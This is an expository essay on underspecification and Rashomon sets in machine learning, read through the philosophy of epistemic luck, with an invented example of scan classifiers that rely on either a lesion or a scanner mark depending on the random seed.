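# Luck in machine learning: when equally accurate models rely on different features

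## Equally accurate models and the kinds of luck

Machine learning is a way of making computer programs by fitting them to examples instead of writing their rules by hand. To make a program that detects a disease in medical scans, developers collect scans for which doctors have recorded the right answer, and an automatic procedure adjusts the program until its answers mostly match the records. The result is a trained model, and a model that sorts its inputs into categories, such as "disease" and "no disease", is a classifier. The type of model that matters most here is the neural network. Its training procedure adjusts a large set of numbers, called weights, and developers don't specify which features of a scan those weights should detect.

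A model may therefore come to rely on a sound feature, such as diseased tissue, whose link to the right answer also holds where people will use the model. Or it may come to rely on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the answer in the collected data but fails when circumstances change. Sometimes both kinds of model do equally well in the developers' tests, and an arbitrary detail of training decides which kind they get. Most epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge, hold that someone who is right merely by luck does not know. These cases raise the question of whether a model that relies on sound features only because of a lucky draw can know the things it gets right.

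### How training picks one model from many

A model's training pipeline consists of the data, the architecture (the layout of the network), the optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the weights), the settings and the random seed. The seed is a number the computer uses to generate the random parts of training, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. Developers usually have no reason to prefer one seed to another, and many just use 0 or 42.

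Training starts from the random weights. The optimiser takes a small batch of examples, measures how far the model's answers fall from the recorded ones (the loss), shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and moves on to the next batch. After many such steps the loss is low and training stops. The developers then try the model on held-out data, examples from the same source that played no part in training. The share it gets right is its validation accuracy. In symbols, the pipeline looks for a model f with a low value of

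R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)],

where X is an input, Y its right answer, ℓ the loss, and E the average over the source of the data. The held-out examples give an estimate of how well the model does on that source.

A good held-out result is evidence that a model will do about as well, on average, on further data from the same source, but it doesn't show which features the model uses. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a pipeline underspecified when it can return many models with equally good held-out performance. This becomes a problem when those models behave differently on data from elsewhere. They compare underspecification to a system of equations with more unknowns than equations. If we know only that x + y = 10, we can't tell whether x is 3 or 6, and checking the sum more carefully won't help.

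D'Amour and colleagues argue that a pipeline that selects models only by held-out performance chooses arbitrarily among these models. Even if one of the candidates relies on sound features, nothing in the pipeline ensures that it is selected. In their experiments, changing the random seed was enough to alter how models behaved on data unlike the training data.

Statisticians had met the same situation under another name. In 2001 Leo Breiman wrote of the "Rashomon effect", after the Kurosawa film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of one event: many different models can fit a dataset about equally well. The Rashomon set makes the idea exact. Fix a class of models, a reference model f₀ (usually the best one available) and a margin ε. The set contains every model f in the class for which

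error(f) ≤ error(f₀) + ε.

If the reference error is 5% and the margin is one percentage point, the Rashomon set contains every model with an error of at most 6%. In *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026) study disagreements within such sets, which they call predictive multiplicity. Models that are about equally accurate overall can give conflicting predictions for the same case, so one model might refuse a loan that another would grant.

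A model belongs to the Rashomon set if it is in the model class and has a low enough error, even if no training run would ever produce it. Underspecification concerns the models that a training pipeline could return, which may be a small and unrepresentative part of the set. For some simple classes, such as decision trees with few branches, researchers can list the whole set. In their experiments, Haghighat and colleagues gathered good models by running several learning algorithms on the same data, which gives a sample of the set but no guarantee about the rest.

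### One hundred scan classifiers

In a hypothetical example with invented figures, a hospital sends every patient with a visible lesion to a special scanner, which prints a small mark in the corner of the image. Its developers train 100 classifiers, changing only the random seed, and each is right on 95% of the validation scans. Twenty rely on the lesion and eighty on the mark. On scans from clinics whose machines don't print the mark, the lesion classifiers are right 94% of the time and the mark classifiers 55%.

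In this hospital, the lesion and the mark always occur together. A classifier that looks for the mark therefore gives the same answers as one that looks for the lesion, and both are wrong on the same 5% of scans, which come from patients who are ill but show no lesion or whose lesion is harmless. Without the mark, the lesion classifiers perform much as before, but the mark classifiers answer "no disease" nearly every time, so their accuracy is roughly the proportion of patients who are healthy.

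A larger validation set from the same hospital would not separate the two sorts of classifier, because the hospital produces no scans with a lesion and no mark, or with a mark and no lesion. D'Amour and colleagues describe the problem as a lack of positivity, a term from causal inference for data in which some relevant combinations of features never appear. A developer who picks one of the hundred classifiers at random has a one-in-five chance of getting a lesion classifier. The expected accuracy on unmarked scans is 0.2 × 94 + 0.8 × 55, or about 63%, although none of the hundred scores close to that. A stress test, an evaluation built to reveal what a model relies on, would quickly separate the two sorts. Erasing the mark from a few dozen images might be enough.

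The example differs from a more familiar failure. D'Amour and colleagues cite a network for diagnosing skin cancer that relied strongly on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around the spots they judged cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the picture does not show. If so, the most accurate model on that data has to use the ink, and training would produce the same defect whatever the seed. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure. In the invented hospital, the mark adds nothing to what the lesion already shows, so a model that relies on the lesion is just as accurate as one that relies on the mark, and the seed determines which one the developers get.

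### Knowledge and the luck it excludes

Philosophers since Plato have asked what knowledge requires beyond true belief. In Plato's *Theaetetus*, Socrates denies that a jury has knowledge when a clever speaker sways it to the right verdict. Until 1963 most epistemologists thought that knowledge was justified true belief, meaning true belief held with good reason. That year Edmund Gettier published two short counterexamples, and others have since built many more like them. Duncan Pritchard uses a familiar one in *Anti-luck epistemology and the Gettier problem* (2015). A farmer, in good light and at close range, sees what looks like a sheep and believes that there is a sheep in the field. The animal is a hairy dog, but there is a sheep hidden behind it. The farmer's belief is true and he has good reason for it, yet intuitively he does not know that there is a sheep in the field.

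The common explanation is that the farmer is right by luck. But not every kind of luck can exclude knowledge, since every belief depends on some luck. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck* illustrates this with a thinker whose senses work and a twin whom a demon deceives about everything. Neither can tell from the inside which one they are, and the thinker is lucky to be the one with reliable senses. If that kind of luck excluded knowledge, nobody would know anything about the world. So epistemologists have had to specify which kinds of luck exclude knowledge.

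Most of them settle on veritic luck, which is luck in a belief's being true, given how the person formed it. The farmer has it, because someone who goes by the look of a dog can be right about a sheep only by accident. Evidential luck is luck in having the evidence one has. For example, a bank robber's mask slips for a moment, and a teller who happens to be looking up sees that the robber is the president of the bank. She was lucky to see the face, but she needs no further luck to be right, so she knows who robbed the bank. Capacity luck is luck in being able to know anything at all. Someone shot in the head is extremely lucky if the bullet misses every region of the brain that thought requires, but she can still know perfectly well that a bullet hit her. Peter Unger pointed out in 1968 that this sort of luck does not prevent knowledge. The encyclopedia calls it "facultative" luck. "Capacity"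 is Pritchard's word, as Medeiros (2018) records in *A abordagem modal da sorte e a epistemologia anti-sorte de Duncan Pritchard*, a survey of Pritchard's theory.

Hamid Vahid criticized the distinction between harmful and harmless luck in 2001, arguing that a justified belief is not knowledge if the person could easily have been unjustified in holding it. In a disputed case from Gilbert Harman, Jill reads a true newspaper report that a political leader is dead and by chance misses the false denial running on television. On Vahid's view, Jill does not know that the leader is dead, although her evidence is excellent. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this rule would also mean that the bank teller lacks knowledge, since she could easily have kept her eyes on the cash drawer. The objection is strong because hardly anyone doubts that the teller knows.

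### Safety

Pritchard defines veritic luck using possible worlds, or ways things might have gone. A world is close if little would have to change to reach it. A true belief is veritically lucky if, in a wide class of close worlds, the person forms a belief in the same way and gets it wrong. The closer those worlds are, the greater the luck. If the sheep had wandered out of the field, the farmer would have looked at the same dog and believed something false. Knowledge correspondingly requires safety, meaning that the belief could not easily have been false, given the method that produced it.

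An error can be very unlikely and still be close, in the sense that only a small change would have produced it. Pritchard (2013), in *There Cannot Be Lucky Knowledge*, illustrates this with a lottery at odds of a billion to one. Someone who concludes from the odds that her ticket has lost is almost certain to be right, yet she does not seem to know it. Pritchard's explanation is that only a few coloured balls would have to fall differently for her to be wrong. If she reads the result in a careful newspaper, she does know. Misprints may well be more common than wins at such odds, but a misprint would require several things to go wrong at the newspaper office. Changing a random seed is a small change, like a different fall of the balls. Even if ninety-nine of the hundred scan classifiers had relied on the lesion, changing one typed number would have been enough to produce the one that did not.

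The test also has to cover beliefs other than the one in question. Suppose someone settles sums by flipping a coin and so comes to believe that 2 + 2 = 4. That belief is true in every world, but the coin could just as easily have led her to believe that 2 + 2 = 5. Pritchard therefore asks whether the same way of forming beliefs leads to any false beliefs in close worlds, including beliefs in other propositions.

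Details of the definition remain open. An earlier version, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Pritchard's 2003 work, calls a belief veritically lucky only if it is false in nearly all nearby worlds where the person forms it in the same manner. If a method would fail in about half of those worlds, whether the belief counts as lucky depends on whether the definition says "nearly all" or "a wide class". Safety is also not enough for knowledge. Avram Hiller and Ram Neta describe a man, Smith, who has good but misleading evidence that Jones owns a Ford, and who infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown will not win a Grammy. Smith knows nothing about Brown, who has no musical talent. The inferred belief is safe because it is true in every close world, but given Smith's evidence he is right only by luck. Pritchard claims only that safety is necessary for knowledge,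 and adds that the person's success must also reflect her own cognitive abilities. Some epistemologists deny that safety is necessary.

### Luck in the features and luck in the answer

These philosophers were writing about people, so applying their terms to the scan classifiers extends their work. It requires assuming, for the sake of argument, that a classifier's answer is a belief, and so the kind of thing that could be knowledge.

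In the original hospital, a mark classifier correctly outputs "disease" for a patient who has the disease, the lesion and the mark. Suppose the scanner could easily have failed to print the mark. Without it, the same network would have output "no disease" for the same patient. That would be a false belief in a different proposition, but it still counts against the classifier because Pritchard's test covers whatever the method produces. The classifier was therefore right about this patient by veritic luck. At a clinic without marks, its position is worse, since it labels nearly everyone healthy and is right about the healthy patients only because they are healthy.

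A lesion classifier at the same clinic receives an unmarked scan with a lesion and correctly outputs "disease". It would still be right nearly every time if the patient, scanner or angle were slightly different, so its correct output is not luck, given the features it uses. But the developers were lucky in their choice of seed, because another seed would probably have produced a mark classifier, which would have output "no disease".

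Luck in having sound features thus differs from luck in being right about a given patient, and the central question is whether the first implies the second. If we compare the network's features to the survivor's undamaged brain, the seed supplies capacity luck, and the lesion classifier can know that the patient is ill. But we can also count the draw of the seed as part of how the answer was produced. The safety test then has to include worlds with other seeds, and eighty of the hundred runs would have given a false answer about this patient. Pritchard's definition is compatible with both descriptions because it holds fixed the way the belief was formed, and philosophers disagree about how much that includes.

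The answer may also differ for the people who use or build the classifier. Suppose that the lesion classifier does know that the patient is ill. A doctor who reads its output relies on something like another person's word, and whether she comes to know that the patient is ill depends partly on her grounds for trusting this classifier rather than one of the other ninety-nine. The developers may not know that their classifier relies on the lesion, but that need not prevent the classifier from knowing that the patient is ill. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, there is wide agreement that a person can know something without also knowing that she meets the conditions for knowledge. But the developers' own belief about the classifier has to meet those conditions too, and so far their only evidence is a validation accuracy of 95%. All hundred runs give that figure, but only twenty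 produce a classifier that relies on the lesion, so a developer who concluded from the figure that hers does would be wrong in the other eighty.

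## The view that luck in training is harmless

One answer to the question about the lesion classifier is that a lucky seed does not diminish the classifier's knowledge. The developers were lucky to get a network that relies on the lesion, but its correct answers are no more accidental than those of a doctor with good eyes. The arguments for this view come from philosophers writing about people. Most apply fairly well to networks, though the comparison with good eyes needs more defence than it first seems to.

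### Unger's three harmless kinds of luck

In 1968 Peter Unger proposed that a person knows something if and only if it is "not at all accidental" that he is right about it. Yamada (2011), in *Getting It Right By Accident*, is unsure whether this is enough for knowledge but certain that it is required. Unger never used the word "luck" for such cases, as Borges (2016) notes in *Bad Luck for the Anti-Luck Epistemologist*, but later philosophers have usually taken "accidental" to mean "lucky". Unger's proposal rules out accident only in the person's being right, so other things about the situation can be accidental to any degree. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists three kinds of luck that Unger counted as harmless.

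With propositional luck, the known fact is an accident. Someone who sees two cars collide knows that they collided, although the collision was pure chance. Likewise, a patient's bad luck in developing a lesion has no bearing on whether a classifier can know that the patient is ill. With existential luck, the knower is lucky to exist, like the only survivor of a plane crash, who knows that she survived. With facultative luck, or capacity luck, the knower is lucky to be able to know things, like a gunshot victim when the bullet missed the vital regions of her brain.

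Whether the seed brings existential luck or capacity luck depends on what we count as the same network. A run with another seed would have started and ended with different weights. If a network is just its weights, that run would have produced a different network, so the lesion classifier exists by luck. If the network is "the hospital's classifier", whatever its weights, it would have existed anyway, and its ability to detect lesions is due to luck. Both kinds of luck are on Unger's list of harmless luck.

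The gunshot victim kept an ability she already had, whereas training gave the network a new one. But luck in gaining an ability seems just as harmless. Baumann (2014), in *No Luck With Knowledge?*, gives the example of a mathematician who is lucky to have the talent to prove Fermat's last theorem. Nobody thinks she fails to know the theorem just because she might have been born with less talent.

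### Lucky evidence

Mylan Engel drew the distinction between evidential and veritic luck in 1992. On his account, a person has veritic luck when, given her evidence, it is a matter of luck that her belief is true. Engel argued that only veritic luck excludes knowledge, because it cuts the connection between the evidence and the fact. In Gettier's own version of the Ford case, Smith infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. Brown happens to be there, but none of Smith's evidence is about him. The bank teller's clear view of the robber's face, by contrast, is excellent evidence about who he is.

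A marked scan from the hospital contains both a lesion and a mark, just as the teller had both a face and a cash drawer in front of her. The seed determined which part of the scan the network responds to, as chance determined where the teller was looking. The lesion is good support for the answer "disease". The teller might miss the next robber's face, but the lesion classifier will respond to the lesion in the next scan too, so in that respect it is better placed than she was.

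At the original hospital, the mark appears only on scans of patients in whom someone has already seen a lesion, so it supports the answer "disease" about as well as the lesion does. If the mark counts as a mark classifier's evidence, a correct answer of "disease" there isn't veritically lucky by Engel's definition. It is by Pritchard's, if the scanner could easily have failed to print the mark. The two definitions agree about clinics without marks, where the absence of a mark is no evidence that a patient is healthy. Under either definition, we can explain what is wrong with a mark classifier without mentioning the seed, which gives some support to the view that the seed doesn't matter.

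### The argument from ubiquity

A more general argument starts from three claims that are each plausible but can't all be true: we know a great deal, luck is incompatible with knowledge, and every true belief involves luck.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends the third claim by examining what theories of knowledge require. Some require good reasons that the person can find by reflection. But the twin whom the demon deceives has equally good reasons, so anyone whose reasons lead to the truth is lucky that they do. Other theories require a reliable way of forming beliefs, or a safe belief. On these theories, the person isn't lucky that the belief is true, but is lucky to have reliable faculties, because the same faculties would fail in the demon's world. Every theory that allows knowledge without infallible evidence includes at least one of these two kinds of requirement. So if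 we know anything about the world, some luck must be compatible with knowledge. *Knowledge and Luck*, by Turri and colleagues, quotes Wittgenstein on this point: "It is always by favour of Nature that one knows something."

In the hospital case, a doctor's eyesight depends on which of her parents' genes she inherited, which is as much a matter of luck as the network's seed. On this argument, anyone who thinks that the seed prevents the lesion classifier from knowing must explain why luck in having sound features excludes knowledge when luck in having sound eyes does not.

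One possible reply is that the argument shows only that some luck in our faculties is harmless. We could not easily have been the demon's victims, because his world is very unlike ours, but the developers could easily have typed another seed. Unger's gunshot victim, however, shows that luck in our faculties can be harmless even when we came close to losing them. The bullet that hit her could very easily have destroyed her capacity to know anything, yet she still knows that it hit her.

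### Pritchard's line, and his move from luck to risk

Pritchard uses several short cases to explain why only some luck keeps a true belief from being knowledge. In one, a woman happens to glance down just as a sniper fires. The bullet misses her, and she sees that her socks don't match. She is lucky to be alive and lucky to have been looking at her feet, but she saw the socks clearly and at close range, so it is no accident that her belief about them is true, given how she formed it. By contrast, someone who believes on a whim that the next person to enter her office will be wearing odd socks may be right, but a whim could just as easily have led her to a false belief. Only the belief formed on a whim is veritically lucky, so only that one falls short of knowledge.

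In *A Problem for Pritchard's Anti-Luck Virtue Epistemology*, Carter states the difference more formally. Harmless luck, which he calls situational, means that in many nearby worlds the person doesn't have this true belief, for whatever reason. The test for veritic luck covers only nearby worlds with the same initial conditions that led to the belief. If those conditions include the finished network, the test excludes worlds where training used a different seed.

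How easily the belief could have been wrong also matters. In Pritchard (2012), *Anti-Luck Virtue Epistemology*, Ernie drops a bag of rubbish down the chute in his building and believes, a few minutes later, that it is in the basement. If a snag in the chute could easily have caught the bag, he doesn't know that it is there. If the chute is clear, he does know, even though some remote mishap might have blocked it. We can add that the builder picked this clear chute at random from a warehouse where most of the chutes had snags. The chute is still clear, and it is hard to believe that Ernie has to know about the warehouse to know where his bag is, or that the builder's random choice deprives him of that knowledge.

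To show why he also requires ability, Pritchard imagines someone who guesses the colour of people's socks by flipping a coin, while a helpful demon changes the socks to match. Her beliefs are always true, and so safe, but they should depend on the facts, and here the facts depend on them. The lesion classifier passes this test, since its output depends on what is in the scan.

Pritchard (2020) revised his view in *Anti-risk Virtue Epistemology* because of a problem that he says nobody else had noticed. On his account, an event is lucky if it happens but could easily not have happened in similar circumstances. Applied to true belief, this implies that a person lacks knowledge if she could easily have failed to form a true belief, even by forming no belief at all. Suppose that someone remembers the date of the Battle of Hastings but is prone to bouts of self-doubt, in which she won't commit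 herself. She could easily have had no belief about the date today, but that is no reason to deny that she knows it.

Pritchard's solution is to ask about risk, which requires first choosing the event we want to avoid, such as a plane crash. For knowledge, he says, that event is the same basis leading to a false belief, so doubt and silence don't count. Sometimes referring a difficult scan to a doctor therefore doesn't count against a lesion classifier, even if it could easily have referred the scan it got right. Focusing on risk also gives Pritchard a better reason for counting errors about other propositions, since a bad basis is dangerous whichever false belief it produces.

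Thinking in terms of risk also makes it easier to say what was wrong at the hospital. Before training, the developers faced an 80% risk of getting a mark classifier. Pritchard allows that we may consider risks other than false belief when we judge how well people conduct an inquiry. Someone who thinks luck in training is harmless can therefore agree that the developers took a serious risk when they trained the classifier, and still hold that there is little risk of the classifier they got making an error on the next scan.

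### Good eyes or a good guess

The move to risk also reveals a weakness in the standard examples, which is that worse luck would have led to ignorance rather than error. The gunshot victim would have had no beliefs if the bullet had hit, and the teller would have had no belief about who the robber was if she had kept her eyes on the drawer. In Carter's own example, a student learns an obscure fact about Napoleon only because a computer glitch put her in the right class, and without the glitch she would never have heard of it. With another seed, however, the hospital would still have had a classifier, and it would probably have output "no disease" for a patient with a lesion and no mark, which is the kind of error Pritchard wants to avoid.

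So the defender needs an example in which worse luck would have led to false beliefs, and inherited eyesight can supply one. Suppose that four of the five children in a family inherit a disorder of colour vision that makes them mistake ripe strawberries for unripe ones. The fifth child sees normally, and she looks at a strawberry and sees that it is ripe. She could easily have inherited the disorder, and then she would have been wrong about the same strawberry. But surely she knows that it is ripe, and we wouldn't take that back on learning about her siblings. Her odds were one in five, the same as the lesion classifier's. If the example is right, luck in one's faculties can be harmless even when most of the alternatives would have produced mistakes.

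Guessing seems different from luck in training because chance enters again with every question. The developers drew the seed once, before any of these patients arrived, and since then the answers have depended on the scans. If the hospital instead picked one of the hundred classifiers at random for each new scan, it would be right about 63% of the time on unmarked scans, and its correct answers would look much more like good guesses. But for the first scan, the same events occur in both arrangements: someone draws a classifier, and it gives an answer. If a lesion classifier is drawn, it processes the scan in the same way in both. It seems most natural to say that the classifier is equally well placed to answer either way, and that the hospital is doing the guessing.

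The same reply helps with a harder case, which Baumann takes from Alvin Goldman. A man picks a thermometer from a basket of a hundred, happens to get the only one that works, and reads off a friend's temperature as 104°F. Goldman and almost everyone else think he doesn't know the temperature. Picking the working thermometer seems very much like drawing a good seed, but the man would have believed whatever any of the hundred showed, so he is like a doctor who trusts a classifier that someone drew at random. The network is like the thermometer, whose reading was no accident. The reply is good, but it narrows the view a great deal, because the seed may be harmless to the classifier's knowledge and still prevent the doctor from learning anything from the classifier.

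Nicholas Rescher would go further and deny that inborn talents are a matter of luck at all. "One has to be there to be lucky", he wrote in 1995, and nobody is there before birth to draw a good or bad talent. Hill (2023), in *Against Epistemic Accounts of Luck*, replies that chance can still be involved, because not every inborn trait is essential to the person who has it. Hill adds that many people would call someone terribly unlucky to be born with a debilitating disease. There is a further reason to doubt that Rescher's remark settles the matter for networks. The seed fixes the starting weights, which are like inborn traits, but it also fixes the order of the examples, which is more like an upbringing because the network already exists when the examples arrive.

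### Whether luck is clear enough to carry the argument

All of this assumes that we can tell luck in having a faculty from luck in being right. Baumann doubts that there is a fact of the matter. We can describe the man with the thermometer as measuring a temperature with a working thermometer, and then he was lucky only in his circumstances. Or we can describe him as measuring it with a thermometer picked at random, and then he was lucky to be right. Baumann thinks that nothing forces us to choose one description over the other. He makes the point precise with a definition in terms of probability. A true belief is lucky if

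P(T | C) ≤ a,

where T is the person's acquiring a true belief on the question, C is her circumstances and way of forming the belief, and a is some threshold.

With a threshold of 0.9, whether a correct answer about an unmarked scan is lucky depends on C. If C is that this lesion classifier reads the scan, the probability is 0.94 and the answer is not lucky. If C is that a classifier drawn from the hundred reads it, the probability is about 0.63 and the same answer is lucky. The definition also explains why the proportion of bad seeds seems to matter. If ninety of the hundred classifiers had relied on the lesion, the second probability would be 0.9 × 0.94 + 0.1 × 0.55, or about 0.90, and the answer would be borderline. Pritchard is concerned with nearness rather than probability, so for him even a few bad seeds would be a problem if other seeds counted at all.

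Baumann thinks that knowledge is compatible with luck of the supposedly harmful kind. Suppose that a woman sets an excellent watch by a stopped clock that happens to show the right time. A year later she looks at the watch and reads the time correctly. Baumann thinks that she now knows what time it is, although the original luck was never removed. He thinks this is because we judge luck by how something began, and knowledge more by ability and performance over time. A lesion classifier that has done well for a year at clinics without marks has a similar history. On Baumann's account, it could be lucky and still have knowledge, so those who think the seed is harmless could accept his conclusion and give up the claim that the luck is of a special, innocent kind.

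Borges thinks the trouble lies in the concept of luck itself. He uses an example from Jennifer Lackey in which Sophie buries a treasure in the only spot in the northwest corner of an island where roses will grow. Vincent, who knows nothing about the treasure, later digs it up while planting a rose bush in that corner. He seems very lucky, yet given his plans and the soil, he was bound to find it. If he is lucky, then an event can be lucky even though it could not easily have failed to happen, and Pritchard's general account of luck is wrong. Pritchard replies that Vincent was surprised but not lucky. Borges answers that if luck has nothing to do with how things look to anyone, then every raindrop that happens to land on a particular flower in an empty jungle is a case of luck.

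On Borges's own account, a person is lucky that something happened only if she was not in a position to know that it would. This makes luck depend on knowledge, so using luck to explain knowledge would be circular. That would be a serious problem for the argument about seeds, because the obvious way to show that the lesion classifier's answer is not lucky would be to show that the classifier was in a position to know it, which is the point in dispute.

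The defender can reply with Hill's objections to similar accounts. In his main example, a servant named Olga reads her dying employer's new will and finds that he has left his fortune to his servants. He falls into a coma before he can change it again, so she is in a position to know that she will inherit. She is still very lucky when the money comes, because he could easily have fallen ill before he wrote the will. If Hill is right, luck doesn't require ignorance, so Borges's circle doesn't arise.

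The defender also doesn't need a general theory of luck. We can check whether a belief is safe without deciding whether Vincent was lucky, and the lesion classifier's answers are safe as long as we hold its weights fixed. Borges's objection doesn't refute that claim. Baumann's is harder to answer, because someone who describes the method as "train a network with an arbitrary seed and use what comes out" will also count the eighty runs that produced a mark classifier. The defender's best reply is that the classifier uses only its weights to get from this scan to this answer. The seed explains why the hospital has these weights, just as the child's genes explain why she has good eyes, but it has no further effect once the scan arrives.

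## The view that how a model was acquired can cost it knowledge

Some epistemologists think a reliable way of answering questions may not give someone knowledge if she acquired it by accident. On their view, a network's history still matters after training has fixed its weights. The argument that the seed is harmless depends on that history no longer mattering.

An invented case shows why this view is appealing. A trainee nurse who wants to learn to read heart traces finds a website where an impostor has posted a hundred rules, twenty of them sound and eighty worthless. She picks one at random, trusts it completely, and happens to have picked a sound one. She uses it to diagnose her next patient correctly, as she would almost any patient. But it is hard to say that she knows what is wrong with him, because she would have trusted a worthless rule just as firmly, and nothing about the way she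 found this one made it likely to be sound. The lesion classifier likewise came from a random draw with a one-in-five chance of a sound result.

Someone who thinks the seed is harmless will answer that the network is like the rule rather than the nurse. So the most important cases are those in which the accident gives a person a new ability of her own.

### Goldman's second-order requirement

Alvin Goldman is the best-known defender of reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, one that produces mostly true beliefs. In *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979), he set out to say when a belief is justified without using other epistemic terms. He answered that a belief's status is "a function of the reliability of the process or processes that cause it", as quoted by his critic Alvin Plantinga in *Reliabilism* (1993). The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's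 *Reliabilism* gives guessing and hasty generalization as examples of unreliable processes, and distinct memory and valid deduction as examples of reliable ones.

On this account, justification already depends partly on the past. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) explains that a conclusion is justified only if its premises were, which depends on how the person came to believe them, and so on back to beliefs that rest on no others, such as perceptual ones. But how the person acquired the process that forms their beliefs makes no difference, so the nurse's diagnosis is justified as long as her rule is reliable.

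Goldman changed this in his book *Epistemology and Cognition* (1986). There a belief is justified if a right system of rules permits it, and a system is right if the processes it permits would produce a high enough share of true beliefs. He also separated processes from methods. Roughly, processes are native and methods are acquired, according to Alston's *Goldman on Epistemic Justification*. Rabinowitz's *The Adequacy of Alvin Goldman's Reliabilist Theory of Justified Belief* (2005) explains that a belief that depends on a method, such as a skill, algorithm or other technique, is fully justified only if the method is reliable and the person acquired it through a suitable second-order process. A second-order process is one that produces or selects ways of forming beliefs. The nurse's rule is reliable, but picking rules at random from an impostor's website is a bad way to get rules, so her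 diagnosis isn't fully justified.

On this account, the requirement is a condition on full justification. It rules out the nurse's knowledge only if knowledge requires full justification, which is a further premise, though a natural one for philosophers who think that knowledge requires justification at all. Rabinowitz notes that Goldman considered several tests for whether a second-order process is reliable but chose none of them. For simplicity, Rabinowitz adopts the test that the methods the process yields must produce more true beliefs than false ones. We could instead ask what share of those methods are themselves reliable. The two tests give different results for the hospital.

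### A brain lesion and a thermometer in the head

Plantinga's most famous case against reliabilism concerns a man with a brain lesion that causes him to hold many absurd beliefs, and also to believe that he has a brain lesion. He has no evidence of a lesion, and in one version three experts from the Mayo Clinic have just assured him that his brain is normal. The process that produces the belief occurs only in people with such a lesion, so the belief is always true, but he plainly doesn't know that he has one.

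Plantinga uses the case to argue against both of Goldman's accounts. If we describe the process narrowly enough, it is highly reliable, so the belief is justified on the 1979 account. It is also justified on the 1986 account, because we can add a rule permitting this one process to a right system of rules without lowering the system's share of true beliefs. Plantinga concludes that a process can be reliable by accident, for example through a freakish malfunction, and that the beliefs it produces are then not knowledge.

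In another of his cases, a burst of cosmic rays damages someone's brain. Whenever she hears the word "prime", she picks a random number below 100,000 and believes that it is not prime. Only 9,592 of those numbers are prime, so she is right about 90% of the time. But her beliefs aren't knowledge, because she would believe the same of any number she picked. They still wouldn't be knowledge if a respected teacher had drilled the habit into her on purpose. The lesion classifier's answers depend on what is in the scan, so this case gives little reason to doubt them.

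The brain lesion is better evidence that origins matter. If we were all born with an organ that silently detected brain damage and made us believe it was there, we might well say that people know when they have a brain lesion. Goldman's second-order requirement explains the difference between the organ and the lesion, if we extend it from methods to native processes. The lesion gives its victim many new ways of forming beliefs, nearly all of them bad, just as most of the hospital's seeds produce a mark classifier. The parallel is imperfect because the victim holds his absurd beliefs alongside the true one, while the eighty mark classifiers are separate networks that the hospital may never use.

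In *Theory of Knowledge* (1990), Keith Lehrer imagines a man called Mr Truetemp. A surgeon has secretly implanted a device in Truetemp's head that measures the temperature and gives him accurate thoughts about it. He accepts these thoughts without wondering where they come from, and never checks them. He thinks that it is 104 degrees, and it is. Lehrer concludes that Truetemp has correct information but doesn't know the temperature, because he has no idea that the information is correct.

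Philosophers often discuss Truetemp together with the brain lesion, but Lehrer's objection is about what Truetemp can tell about his own thoughts, not how he got the device. The surgeon built the device to be accurate. If the surgeon is good at this, Truetemp's ability comes from a reliable second-order process, and Goldman's requirement gives no reason to deny that he knows. If Lehrer is right, however, none of the hundred classifiers knows anything, whatever its seed, because none has grounds for trusting its own answers. The case would be about acquisition if the surgeon instead took the device from a box in which only twenty of a hundred work, but it isn't obvious that this would leave Truetemp worse off.

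The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy groups Lehrer's example with an earlier one by Laurence BonJour. Norman has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance but no evidence that he has it, and one day he finds himself believing the President is in New York. Jack Lyons thinks BonJour's description leads us to assume that Norman got his power recently and strangely, from radioactive waste or a "neurosurgical prank". On Lyons's theory, a belief that a person did not infer from other beliefs is justified only if it comes from a system that developed through a combination of learning and innate constraints. Clairvoyance from a prank fails this test. The lesion classifier arguably passes it, with its architecture in place of innate constraints, but so does every mark classifier.

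In 1992 Goldman suggested that we keep mental lists of approved and disapproved ways of forming beliefs, based on what we take their track records to be, and judge new cases by their resemblance to items on the lists. Norman's clairvoyance resembles extra-sensory perception, which many people distrust. If that is why we deny that Norman is justified, our reaction is poor evidence that an accidental origin rules out knowledge. The same doubt applies to our reaction to Truetemp.

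### Proper function and ability

Plantinga responds by requiring that a person's faculties work properly, as their "design plan" specifies. The brain lesion and the cosmic rays cause malfunctions, so the resulting beliefs fail the test no matter how often they are true. Peter Graham's version, also described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, borrows a historical account of function from Larry Wright and Ruth Millikan. On such accounts, a thing's function is the effect that explains why it is there. Hearts are for pumping blood because pumping blood kept our ancestors, and so their hearts, going.

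This version favours the lesion classifier more than we might expect. During training, the optimiser kept the network's response to lesions because that response lowered the loss. That part of the network therefore has the function of detecting lesions, even though the seed decided which response got started. The cosmic rays, by contrast, did not preserve the habit because it worked. But the optimiser also kept the mark classifier's response to the mark because it lowered the loss. At a clinic without marks, a mark classifier is like a compass next to a magnet, working as it should in conditions that don't suit it. So proper function doesn't separate the two sorts of classifier by their origins, and it gives us no reason to count the seed's role against either.

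Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and, by chance, assembling an exact physical duplicate of him. On historical accounts of function, the duplicate's eyes have no function because they have no history, so they can't be working properly. If knowledge requires proper function, the duplicate doesn't know that there is a tree in front of it, although it sees the tree exactly as Davidson would. Some philosophers accept this, and others think it refutes the theory. Anyone in the second group will find it hard to believe that a bad seed lottery deprives a network of knowledge, since training did far more to fit the network to its task than lightning did to fit the duplicate's eyes for seeing.

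Virtue epistemologists, who explain knowledge through the knower's abilities, have another account of why the man with the brain lesion lacks knowledge. Pritchard points out that the man's belief is safe, since the lesion guarantees that it is true, but the man lacks an ability to which we can credit his success. For Pritchard, a disposition to form beliefs counts as an ability only if it is reliable and fits in with the person's other dispositions. His example is the chicken-sexer of philosophical legend, who can tell male chicks from female without being able to say how. Her skill works together with her eyesight, and we would doubt that she knew the chicks' sexes if those she sorted as male and female looked exactly alike to her.

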